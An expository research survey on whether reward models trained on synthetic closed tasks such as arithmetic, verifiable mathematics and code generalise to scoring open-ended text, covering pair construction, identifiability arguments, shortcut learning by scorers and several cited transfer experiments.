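# Whether reward models trained on synthetic closed tasks generalise to open-ended text generation

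## Reward models, closed tasks and three meanings of transfer

A reward model is a learned function that scores what a language model writes. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, or it takes two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use it mainly for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the language model (called the policy) produces responses and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They can also use it without further training, by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called "best-of-n" selection. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third use, filtering machine-written text before it enters a new training set.

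Some tasks need a learned scorer because only a person can tell whether a result is good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trains a model on such tasks, including continuing a story in a cheerful tone and summarising a news article. The researchers showed people four candidate texts, recorded which one each person picked, and fitted a reward model to the choices, using 5,000 for style and 60,000 for summarisation. The choices were unreliable. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing gives 25%, and with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

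Arithmetic has neither problem. A program can write a million multiplication problems overnight, solve them, and attach a wrong answer to each, and nobody will dispute which answer is wrong. The hope is to train the scorer where labels are cheap and exact, then use it where they are expensive and disputed. Whether this works is several questions, because researchers use "transfer" and "generalisation" to mean at least three things. Separating them requires understanding how a scorer learns, where its training pairs come from, and what makes a task closed.

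### Learning a score from pairs

The usual recipe, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out step by step, starts from a language model that already follows instructions. The developer adds one linear layer on top of the model's final embedding, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The training data are pairs: for each prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

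$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs.

For the prompt "What is 37 × 46?", the better response is 1,702 and the worse is 1,712. If the reward model currently scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.223, the preference probability is 1/1.223, or about 0.82, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size $1-p$, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model has in the wrong order affect the weights most, though correctly ordered pairs still have some effect.

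The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss. This is why Liu and colleagues note that the objective constrains relative but not absolute rewards. The loss also has no term for prompts outside the data, so training on arithmetic pairs alone does not determine the score of an essay.

If every solution to a closed task is labelled right or wrong, a developer can train the scorer as an ordinary classifier on those labels instead of on pairs. Its score can then be read as the probability that a solution is correct. Comparisons are the main method for open text because people find them easier than absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues report that their labellers had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale.

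### Where the pairs come from

A synthetic pair, in the strict sense, is one whose order follows from the process that made it. There are three common processes.

One way is to corrupt a correct answer, which is how the 1,712 above was made. The correct working is 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 6 = 222, which total 1,702. Changing 222 to 232 makes the total 1,712. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), a language model edits its own correct solutions, replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens to produce a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, are more careful. They start with a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified, insert an error at a chosen step, and recompute everything downstream from the false result. They then use the prover again to confirm that the bad step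 doesn't follow from the earlier ones, which matters because an edited step can still be derivable.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that corruption yields "artificial and unnatural errors". A scorer trained on these errors may learn to detect tampering rather than real mistakes.

Sorting avoids this by using the errors that models make unprompted. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) set the pattern by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem and labelling each by whether it reaches the correct final answer. Any correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem can then form a pair. *HSRM* (2026) does much the same with 64 samples. A program extracts each solution's final answer, normalises the format and compares the result with the answer key. Where the rules fail (a square root, an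 embedded unit, several plausible answers), a language model decides whether the two are equivalent.

These labels can be wrong, because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning and the checker can reject a right number in an odd format. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) addresses both faults by keeping the written critiques of a solution in its training set only if more than half of them agree with the checker. Kamoi and colleagues instead have language models write logical deductions and proofs in a formal, machine-readable language, then use Z3, an automated solver, or Isabelle, a theorem prover, to label every step. This produces 40,000 labelled steps. Half of the steps are wrong, with errors the models made themselves.

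The remaining process pairs a reference answer with a model's answer and treats the reference as better. *TOUMAII* (2026) builds 4.5 million pairs this way for tool calling, where a model must output the right function names with the right arguments. Its cleaning step mostly removes pairs in which the model's call scored the same as the reference on every count. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) has no such check. It trains a judge to estimate whether an answer came from the reference set or from the model. On multiplication, the judge's accuracy falls towards 50% as the model's answers become correct, so the "reference" label indicates a better answer only while the model is worse than the reference.

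Open text depends more on that assumption. In the dataset of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the accepted response in 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs (91%). The order may well be right in nearly all of them, but it rests on the expert's judgement, and another expert could contest it.

A fourth kind of pair, labelled by another language model, often goes by the same name but needs to be kept separate. *TUR-DPO* (2026) samples four candidates per prompt on standard mathematics sets and has a language model rank them, alongside a small set of automatic checks. These pairs are synthetic, since no person labelled them, but they are not closed even when the task is, because their order depends on the model's judgement. The researchers had to calibrate that judgement against 200 examples per domain that two people had labelled, whereas comparing 1,702 with 1,712 needs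 no such calibration. Mahan and colleagues point to evidence that labels of this sort can diverge from human preferences, and Kamoi and colleagues regard step labels from stronger models as merely distilling those models' abilities. If a reward model trained on such pairs did well on essays, its success might come from preferences about prose that the judge already had.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. For its image-and-text data, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using a language model to insert subtle errors into good conversational answers (a changed object, a wrong attribute, a miscalculation) and treating the edited version as the rejected one. The editing determines which answer ranks higher, but the task, conversation about a picture, is mostly open. A study can therefore be strict about how its pairs are made without being strict about whether its tasks are closed,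 or the reverse.

### What makes a task closed

A task is closed if a fixed rule can mark any answer right or wrong, as in multiplication. Open-ended generation means producing text, such as an essay, advice or a poem, for which many outputs would be acceptable and no answer key exists. Many tasks don't fit neatly into either category.

A mathematical proof written in the formal language Lean can be marked as mechanically as a product, because a small core program checks each inference. But the check covers only the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, point out that Lean cannot certify that the statement expresses the problem somebody meant to pose. One audit they cite lists 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings range from vacuous statements to unprovable ones. Checking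 a formal proof is therefore a closed task once the translation into formal language is fixed, but the translation itself is not. A proof in ordinary prose is either valid or not, but no fixed rule can determine which. Whether it is a good proof, short and illuminating, is about as open as any question about an essay.

Summarisation is less closed than it looks. Researchers have long trained summarisers on ROUGE, a program that counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference. ROUGE is a fixed rule, but it's the wrong one, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. Ziegler and colleagues used human choices instead because they thought programmatic rewards were poor proxies for the real goal. Even human choices did not give a clear standard. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written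 references, though not to a baseline that took the source's first three sentences. The case suggests reading the definition of a closed task more strictly, so that the rule must both be computable and determine what "better" means for the task.

Many real requests combine a closed part, which a program can check, with an open part, which it can't. If a user asks for a fourteen-line poem, a program can count the lines but can't judge whether the poem is worth reading, so fourteen lines of nonsense would pass. A reward model trained only on checkable constraints has not been trained to judge the rest of the response.

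A single response can contain both closed and open-ended parts. A tool call is closed as long as its arguments are numbers, dates and names. The pipeline in *TOUMAII* discards any pair whose reference call contains a free-text value longer than 30 words, because no reliable test exists for whether two such passages mean the same thing. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it is a rare case where someone had to set a boundary between closed and open-ended text.

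Evaluators have reason to test reward models against both human preferences and correctness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) assembles 16,038 preference labels from crowdsourced human votes and, separately, correctness labels on responses that a language model produced for existing benchmarks. Style affects the votes but not the correctness labels, and it should affect the votes if it is part of what people want.

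### Verifiers, and the kinds of reward model

A verifier is a program or a model that checks a response against a reference. Gupta and Joshi write it as $V(x, y, y^*)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $y^*$ is the reference, which may be an answer key or a suite of tests for a computer program. The output is 1 or 0. When this output serves directly as the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it now underlies most open reasoning models. A reward model, $r(x, y)$, takes only the prompt and the response. The reason for wanting one on open-ended text is that it can score a response when no reference exists, though the score may not be meaningful.

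Verifiers also err, some by rejecting correct answers and others by accepting wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics are nearly always right when they accept an answer (precision of at least 0.99), but on average they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers (recall of 0.86 to 0.93), often over notation, as when the key has "1/2" and the response has "0.5". On general-science questions, recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58. Test suites for computer programs tend to make the opposite error and pass wrong programs, and language models used as verifiers also usually lean towards accepting. The description "cheap and exact" therefore fits the checking of integer products but is generous for much of what researchers call verifiable.

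The term "verifier" can refer to a reward model or to a checker that has the answer key. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* uses it for a reward model, a learned scorer that sees no answer key when it is in use. *V-STaR* (2024) likewise glosses the term as an "outcome-supervised reward model", and Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, notes that reward models are called "verifier" and "evaluator" in different contexts. When a paper reports that a verifier generalises, it is therefore worth checking which kind it tested.

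A scalar reward model, the kind described above, is a language model with a linear layer that outputs a number. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, and is trained to reach the verdicts in the data. A language model prompted to compare two responses without any such training is a zero-shot judge. Mahan and colleagues compared the three on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs about general instruction following, using the same 8-billion-parameter model throughout. As a zero-shot judge, it picked the preferred response 52% of the time when it had to answer at once and 68% when it could reason first. After training on pairs from the same collection, both the scalar and generative versions reached about 73 to 74%. These figures are pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the scorer prefers the response with the better label,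 which is an imperfect measure. The 68% shows that a language model can judge open-ended text fairly well before anyone has trained it as a reward model, so if it scores well on essays after arithmetic training, it may have had that ability from the start.

Scalar and generative models can each score a whole response or its parts. A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Given the corrupted multiplication, it should pass 37 × 40 = 1,480 and mark down 37 × 6 = 232. The last line, 1,480 + 232 = 1,712, is harder to score because the addition is correct but the result is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe two conventions that disagree on such lines. One labels a step by its local correctness, the other by its expected contribution to the final answer. To score a whole solution, Kamoi and colleagues take the minimum of its step scores, on the view that a solution is only as good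 as its worst step.

Step labels are expensive when people supply them, and people disagree about them even in mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues mention a benchmark whose makers discarded 30% of the annotated solutions for low agreement. The common automatic substitute is the rollout, which *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) defines as letting a model continue from the partial solution many times and recording the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. The paper's own method measures how much a step raises the model's probability of the correct answer relative to some wrong ones, and it cuts labelling time by 84%. Both methods need a known correct answer. An essay has no such answer, and it is hard to say what would count as its first wrong step.

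### Reward transfer, method transfer, policy transfer

Reward transfer, the meaning most people have in mind, is when the same trained reward model scores open-ended text well without further training. A simple test is to train the model on multiplication problems, freeze its weights, and check whether it picks the essay that readers prefer from a pair. *VeriBound* (2026) formally states a version of this for process reward models. The reward model trains on tasks whose steps a tool such as Z3 or Isabelle can label, and the aim is to bound its expected error on test tasks that such tools may be unable to handle. These test tasks include competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which still have answer keys, so they are much closer to the training tasks than essays are to multiplication.

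In method transfer, a way of learning rewards that works on a closed task also works on open-ended text when the reward model is retrained from scratch. Bou and colleagues test this claim by running one procedure on four-digit multiplication and again on research grant abstracts. They train a new reward model for each task, so the one trained on multiplication isn't used to score the abstracts.

Policy transfer is about the writer. A policy trains on closed-task rewards, and afterwards its open-ended text is better as well.

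Each of these kinds of transfer could occur without the other two. In a hypothetical case of reward transfer alone, a scorer trained on corrupted multiplications ranks essays much as readers do, perhaps because the underlying language model could already recognise careful writing and the arithmetic training happened to bring that ability out. Applying the same corruption recipe to essays, by swapping words and deleting clauses, produces a new scorer that is very good at detecting swapped words but ranks intact essays at chance. A policy trained on multiplication with the original scorer multiplies better, but its writing doesn't change because its training never included an essay.

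Suppose a judge learns to tell reference answers to multiplication problems from a model's attempts, and does so by learning to multiply. It gives essays arbitrary scores, and the policy trained against it writes no better than before. But a new judge, trained by the same procedure on admired essays and a model's imitations, scores essays in line with what readers admire. The training method has then transferred to essays, even though the arithmetic judge has not.

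In a hypothetical case of policy transfer alone, a policy rewarded for correct answers to multiplication problems learns to review its drafts. It also does this when writing essays, and readers confirm that the essays improve. The scorer that trained it cannot distinguish the improved essays from the old ones. Retraining the scorer on essays fails because the labellers disagree too much for their labels to show any pattern.

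These cases are invented, and real results may be less tidy. A stronger base model plausibly helps with all three kinds of transfer, so they could easily rise together across a set of experiments. Even then, we could not infer one from another. In the basic form of RLVR, for example, a program supplies the reward and there is no learned reward model. If a policy trained this way becomes better at writing essays, that is a real finding about the policy, but not evidence that a reward model transfers.

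## Why arithmetic pairs leave the scoring of open text undetermined

The argument that training on closed pairs cannot settle how a reward model scores open text has three premises:

1. Pairs determine a reward only along the differences they contain.
2. The two responses in a closed pair differ in correctness and in little else.
3. The quality of open text depends on other differences as well.

If all three hold, many reward functions fit the arithmetic pairs equally well but rank essays differently. How a scorer trained on those pairs ranks essays therefore depends on something other than the pairs, and it may still rank them well.

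### Two rewards that fit the same pairs

Suppose that every response has two features, correctness $c$ and vividness $v$, each between 0 and 1, and consider two reward functions:

$$r_+ = c + 0.5v, \qquad r_- = c - 0.5v$$

| Response | $c$ | $v$ | $r_+$ | $r_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,702" (correct product) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "1,712" (wrong product) | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vivid essay, no errors | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
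| Plain essay, no errors | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

On the arithmetic pair, both functions give a score difference of 1, a preference probability of about 0.73 and a loss of about 0.31. These values would be the same if both products appeared in the same colourful sentence, because $v$ would be equal on the two sides and cancel in the subtraction. The two functions therefore have the same loss on every arithmetic pair, and adding more of these pairs would not distinguish them. Yet they rank the two essays in opposite orders, with the vivid one first under $r_+$. A single essay pair would distinguish the functions, because if a reader preferred the vivid essay, the loss would be about 0.55 under $r_+$ and 0.85 under $r_-$.

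Which function does training arrive at? Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive a formula that answers this for a scalar reward model. The score is the inner product of a weight vector with $h_{x,y}$, the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. They assume that training changes only the weight vector. One gradient step on a training pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ then changes the score of any other response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ by

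$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta\,(1-p)\,\big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the right order. The training pair enters only through the difference between its two representations, which is the first premise in mathematical form.

In the example, the representation is $(c, v)$, and the answers in every arithmetic pair differ by $(1, 0)$. Each training step increases the weight on correctness and leaves the weight on vividness unchanged. The trained scorer therefore rates vivid essays above plain ones if the vividness weight started at 0.5, and below them if it started at −0.5. With random starting weights, the two outcomes are equally likely.

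### A score of 95% without multiplication

The scorer may not learn correctness, as the example assumed it does. Suppose that a program makes each wrong answer by drawing a random number. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so 37 × 46 must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42. A random wrong answer ends in a different digit nine times out of ten. A scorer that checks only the last digit therefore gets 90% of pairs right and guesses on the other 10%, getting half of those right. Its pairwise accuracy is 95% even though it has not learned to multiply.

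A second check is to add up a number's digits until one digit remains. This gives 1 for both 37 and 46, so their product must also reduce to 1 × 1 = 1, as 1,702 does. A random wrong answer passes both checks about once in 90 times, which raises accuracy to about 99.4%.

Corrupting answers more carefully helps, but only against shortcuts the developer has thought of. The wrong answer 1,712 passes the last-digit check because it ends in 2, but fails the digit-sum check because its digits reduce to 2. The wrong answer 1,792 passes both checks.

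An experiment by Razin and colleagues leaves the same doubt. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 synthetic pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Both responses in a pair list the network's ten points, but only the better one lists them in an order that forms such a route. On new networks, a scalar reward model scored the valid route higher 98.0% of the time.

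The networks contain, on average, about 17 of the 45 possible links. If the invalid orders were random, a scorer that checked a single step of the route would be right about 81% of the time, and one that checked three of the ten steps would be right about 97% of the time. A scorer could therefore reach the reported accuracy by checking most of a route or only some of it.

None of these shortcuts applies to essays. A network that had learned the last-digit check would still give an essay a score, but the arithmetic pairs would not have determined that score.

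### What unlimited comparisons could identify

A reward function is partially identifiable if several different functions fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much different kinds of data leave open. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. An application is a function $g$ that takes a reward function and returns what the developer wants from it, such as the best policy. If $R^*$ is the true reward, the data are sufficient for the application when, for every candidate $R'$,

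$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

Ambiguity can be harmless under this definition. Using $r_+$ or $r_-$ gives the same result for a developer who wants only correct arithmetic products, but different results for one who wants good essays.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward for each move. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the move appends that token to the text. Mathematics and code have rules that supply the reward, but most other tasks do not.

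Suppose a judge compares complete sequences from the starting states and makes errors in the Bradley-Terry pattern, so that errors are more likely when the sequences' total rewards are closer. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward except for two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, shifts reward between the moves of a sequence but changes the total for every complete sequence by the same amount, so it affects no comparison. The second is any change to the reward for moves that the agent can't reach from the starting states.

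If every starting state is an arithmetic prompt, no sequence of tokens leads to a state that begins with a request for an essay. The rewards for essays written in response to such requests can therefore take any values without affecting any arithmetic comparison.

Exact labels determine rewards less fully than noisy ones in this framework. How often a judge errs on a pair of sequences shows how far apart they are in value, but a judge who never errs shows only their order, which stays the same when all the rewards are multiplied by any positive number. Synthetic arithmetic pairs have exact labels, since 1,702 is always preferred to 1,712. They give the direction of the preference but not its strength, which a scorer would need to weigh a factual slip in an essay against dull prose.

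Skalse and colleagues also consider a reward learned in one environment and used in another. They conclude that if the reachable states are very different, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. They also prove that much smaller differences can leave the reward unconstrained for some kinds of data, including expert demonstrations. That theorem has little bearing here because it requires a change in how actions lead to new states, and appending a token works the same way in an essay as in a sum.

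The theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of the judge. Real training sets provide neither, so in practice the data should usually leave more of the reward undetermined than the theorems suggest. The theorems also assume that the reward can be any table of numbers, with a separate entry for each move and no link between similar texts, and this has the opposite effect. A neural network scores sums and essays with the same weights, so training on one will usually change the scores of the other. The dispute over transfer is largely about this kind of inductive bias, which the theorems don't cover because they describe only the information in the pairs.

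### Standards the pretrained model may already have

The main objection to the first premise is that a language model's representations may already separate good writing from poor, because the model was pretrained on an enormous amount of text before it saw any pairs. Training on arithmetic pairs might then only need to connect the reward to that existing distinction.

Suppose the representation in the example has a third feature, general quality $q$, which is high for both correct sums and good essays. Each arithmetic difference is then $(1, 0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, so each training step raises the weight on $q$ and therefore the reward for good essays. The premise is still literally true, because the reward moves only along differences in the pairs. But these differences are in the model's representation, and they may include more features than the developer intended.

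A small experiment by Razin and colleagues illustrates this mechanism. They trained reward models to prefer agreement over disagreement on 80 prompts, each asking whether the model agrees with some statement. The preferred responses used words such as "yes" and "sure", and the rejected ones "no" and "never". The researchers then tested the models on paraphrases built around new words, such as "absolutely" and "nope", and the scalar reward models ranked every pair correctly. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) report transfer between less similar tasks, where a reward model trained on Python problems picked the right answer to 84% of US history questions.

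A larger experiment by Razin and colleagues supports the objection much less. They trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. As scalar reward models, these reached 97.1% accuracy on unseen mathematics pairs from the same collection, but 48.7%, about chance, on pairs from UltraFeedback, the general instruction-following collection that Mahan and colleagues also used. A generative version, whose reward is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the response is correct, reached 97.9% on the mathematics pairs and 54.0% on UltraFeedback.

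The UltraFeedback test has only 200 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. But the same six language models reached 75.2% on it after training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Their representations were evidently good enough to support a useful scorer of general responses, and training on the mathematics pairs didn't bring that ability out. The result shows that models can reach near-perfect accuracy on closed tasks with no visible transfer to general responses. It doesn't rule out that closed tasks could bring out the ability in other settings, because the models were small and the training problems were ordinary mathematics rather than synthetic arithmetic.

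### Surface cues in implicit reward models

The route through representations also depends on how a model computes its reward. The scalar models above are explicit reward models. An implicit reward model has no extra linear layer. Its reward is the change in how probable the language model finds a response, compared with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before training:

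$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained language model and $\beta$ is a fixed positive constant. The developer can train both types on the same pairs with the same loss, but earlier studies had found that implicit models generalise worse. Razin and colleagues set out to explain why.

One suggested explanation was that an implicit model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment counts against this. The implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but couldn't generate any valid routes.

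Their explanation is that implicit models rely more on surface cues, meaning the particular tokens in a response. In an explicit model, the effect of a training step on a new response depends on how its representation aligns with those of the training pair. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the tokens match. If they do, the reward moves in the intended direction. If they differ but are both likely in the same position, the effect can reverse, so that raising the reward of "sure" can lower the reward of "absolutely". On the paraphrased agreement test, the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, having learned the opposite of the intended preference for the new words.

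A theorem in the same paper proves this failure for a simple case with one-token responses and fixed representations. In this case, training changes the output weights only for tokens that appear as responses in the data. For two tokens that don't appear, the difference in reward stays at zero and accuracy at 50%, however long training lasts. If every arithmetic answer were a single number token, an implicit reward model of this kind would give both words in any pair the same reward. An explicit model could still rank them if the representations had the right structure.

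Implicit models trained on UltraFeedback did worse than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased the test responses (57.9% against 68.7%), but better on the mathematics pairs of another benchmark, RewardBench (73.7% against 51.3%). After training on mathematics, the implicit models scored 47.5% on UltraFeedback, about as poorly as the explicit ones. Avoiding token-level cues therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make mathematical preferences carry over to general ones.

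### Worked solutions differ in more than correctness

The second premise is easiest to accept when the answers are just products, without working. Worked solutions are prose, and some are clearer, better organised or more relevant than others. If correct solutions also tend to be clearer, a scorer might learn to reward clarity, which readers of essays value too.

Whether training on arithmetic pairs rewards clarity depends on how consistently the correct solutions are clearer. Suppose they are clearer by 0.4 in 70% of pairs and less clear by 0.4 in the other 30%. If the weights on correctness and clarity start at zero, the first training step moves them along the average difference in correctness and clarity, which is $(1, 0.16)$, so clarity gains a small positive weight.

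This advantage disappears with long enough training. If the representations are fixed and the scorer can order every pair correctly, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that separates every pair by at least 1. Razin and colleagues use this result in their theorem about explicit models. In the example, that vector is $(1, 0)$, because any weight on clarity would narrow the gap in one of the two groups of pairs. Clarity keeps a weight only if no pair goes against the correlation. If the correct solution were clearer by 0.4 in every pair, the vector would be about $(0.86, 0.34)$.

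This calculation lets the scorer judge correctness directly. A weak scorer that can't follow the working may rely on clarity for longer, because clarity alone would rank 70% of the pairs correctly. But it would reward clarity as a sign of correctness. If the model writing the solutions tended to be brief and confident when wrong and full of second thoughts when right, the same process would teach the scorer to prefer untidy writing.

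How well the second premise holds also depends on how the developer makes the pairs. Editing a few tokens of a correct solution barely changes its clarity, so the premise is nearly true of corrupted pairs. It is less accurate when the developer sorts a model's own solutions by their final answers, because style can then vary. The more fully a pair isolates correctness, the less information it contains about anything else. A developer who deliberately made the preferred solutions clearer as well would be adding a judgement about prose, and the pairs would no longer be purely closed.

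### Correctness in open text

According to the third premise, correctness is one of several things that matter in open text. One could object that it matters so much that the rest is secondary. In medical advice, a history essay or an explanation of tax law, a response with a serious error is usually worse than one without, however well written it is.

The two reward functions are consistent with this. Suppose a vivid essay ($v = 0.8$) gets its central claim wrong, so that $c = 0$. It scores 0.4 under $r_+$ and −0.4 under $r_-$, while the plain, accurate essay scores 1.1 and 0.9, so both functions rank the accurate essay higher. If arithmetic training taught a general sense of correctness, that would be enough to decide many comparisons between open-ended responses.

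Correctness would settle fewer comparisons when the errors are small. An essay with forty factual claims, one of them wrong, might have a correctness of 0.975. If that essay is also the vivid one, it scores 1.375 under $r_+$, against 1.1 for the plain essay, and 0.575 under $r_-$, against 0.9. The functions disagree again because arithmetic pairs contain no information about how much vividness should make up for one factual error. Competent writers, human or machine, often produce responses with few or no serious errors, and arithmetic pairs don't determine how to rank those responses. Correctness may not apply to poems at all.

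The objection also holds only if the scorer has learned correctness in general. Checking a multiplication has little in common with checking a date. Learning to use the last-digit check, or even to multiply, does not teach a model when the Treaty of Westphalia was signed. If the model scores historical claims well, it must have learned the history in pretraining.

### Competence that came with the base model

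The appeals to pretrained standards and to factual correctness therefore both rely on the base model, the language model from which the developer builds the scorer. A defender of the underdetermination argument can accept any success on essays and reply that the pairs left the essay scores open and the base model's own competence determined them.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide evidence that base models fill gaps of this kind. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of openly available language models. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that one developer's Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the same developer's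 Llama-based model, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The new study uses 54 versions of the question, half framed positively ("the greatest thing ever") and half negatively ("the worst thing ever"). On the positive versions, Llama-based models rank words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models do, and Gemma-based models rank words about relationships higher. The pattern reverses on the negative versions, as one would expect if their values differ. The difference already appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models give these words before any reward training. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, changing only the base model, the difference reappeared and persisted.

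The answers "Love" and "Freedom" give a real example of what $r_+$ and $r_-$ illustrate, since they come from two scorers that were fitted to the same pairs but disagree about a question with no answer key. The preference data in that study also covered far more than arithmetic, so a base model would presumably have more influence after training on multiplication alone. However, one-word answers are very different from essays, and the scorers differed in values rather than competence. Clymer and colleagues offer evidence that bears more closely on competence. They found a correlation of 0.7 between their reward models' accuracy on new kinds of text and the accuracy of a baseline that picks whichever response is more probable under the untrained model.

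Arithmetic training might improve a model's scoring of essays without teaching it anything about essays. A base model may be able to judge them but do so unreliably when simply asked, and the training might make that ability easier to reach. If so, the trained scorer should rank essays better than the same base model does without the training. If the scorer's performance comes entirely from the base model, the two should perform about equally well, and changing the base model should alter the rankings much more than changing the arithmetic pairs does.

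## Reward models trained on mathematics and code, tested on other text

Several experiments since 2023 have trained reward models on mathematics, code or logic, tested them on other material, and compared them with their untrained base models or something close to them. None trained on synthetic arithmetic alone. The tests range from harder problems of the same kind to internet forum comments that readers voted on. Distance from the training data explains only some of the results. One reward model trained on mathematics, code and logic fell below chance on new reasoning problems, while another trained on Python did well on US history.

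### Harder problems of the same kind

The smallest shift is from easy problems, which developers can label reliably, to hard ones. In 2023, Clymer and colleagues tested this with six pairs of easy and hard tasks, ranking difficulty by how many English speakers could judge an answer. They trained their largest reward model, built on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA that is now several generations old, on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles. It then picked the right answer to 75% of much harder matrices, where guessing would give 50%. Results were worse on other tasks, and the researchers' list of 15 shifts that standard fine-tuning handles badly includes the one from easy to hard programming problems.

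*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, compares process reward models, which score each step, with outcome reward models, which score only the whole solution. It tests a scalar and a generative version of each, all trained on mathematics solutions whose steps people had labelled. The test problems ranged from school word problems to olympiad questions. Among the scalar models, the process version did better overall but slightly worse on the two olympiad-level sets at the larger model size. Among the generative models, the outcome version was usually ahead, and its lead widened on the same two sets. Scoring each step seems to generalise to harder problems less well than scoring the whole solution.

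One likely reason is length. Suppose a process model passes a correct step 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It would pass every step of a correct ten-step solution 82% of the time, but every step of a correct fifty-step solution only 36%. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under assumptions about how errors vary and correlate, the expected squared error of a process model's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the bound for an outcome model doesn't depend on length.

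Longer solutions also give the writer more chances to make a mistake and correct it. In the mathematics test set, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and the process models did particularly badly on these. Their training data treats everything after the first error as wrong. This would presumably do more harm with essays, because a weak paragraph seldom ruins an essay the way a wrong line ruins a calculation.

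### Other subjects with an answer key

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether the benefits of training reward models on mathematics extend to other subjects. The researchers trained reward models on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. For the mathematics solutions, they trained process models with a label for every step, obtained from rollouts, and outcome models with a label for only the final answer. They then used each model to select the best of 64 responses. On mathematics problems, the process models did better at every size. On other tasks, the 9-billion-parameter process model was better than the outcome model at programming but worse at graduate science questions, while the 32-billion-parameter process model was better at science but worse at programming. The benefit of step labels in mathematics therefore did not reliably extend to other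 tasks, even though both versions had also trained on code and chat.

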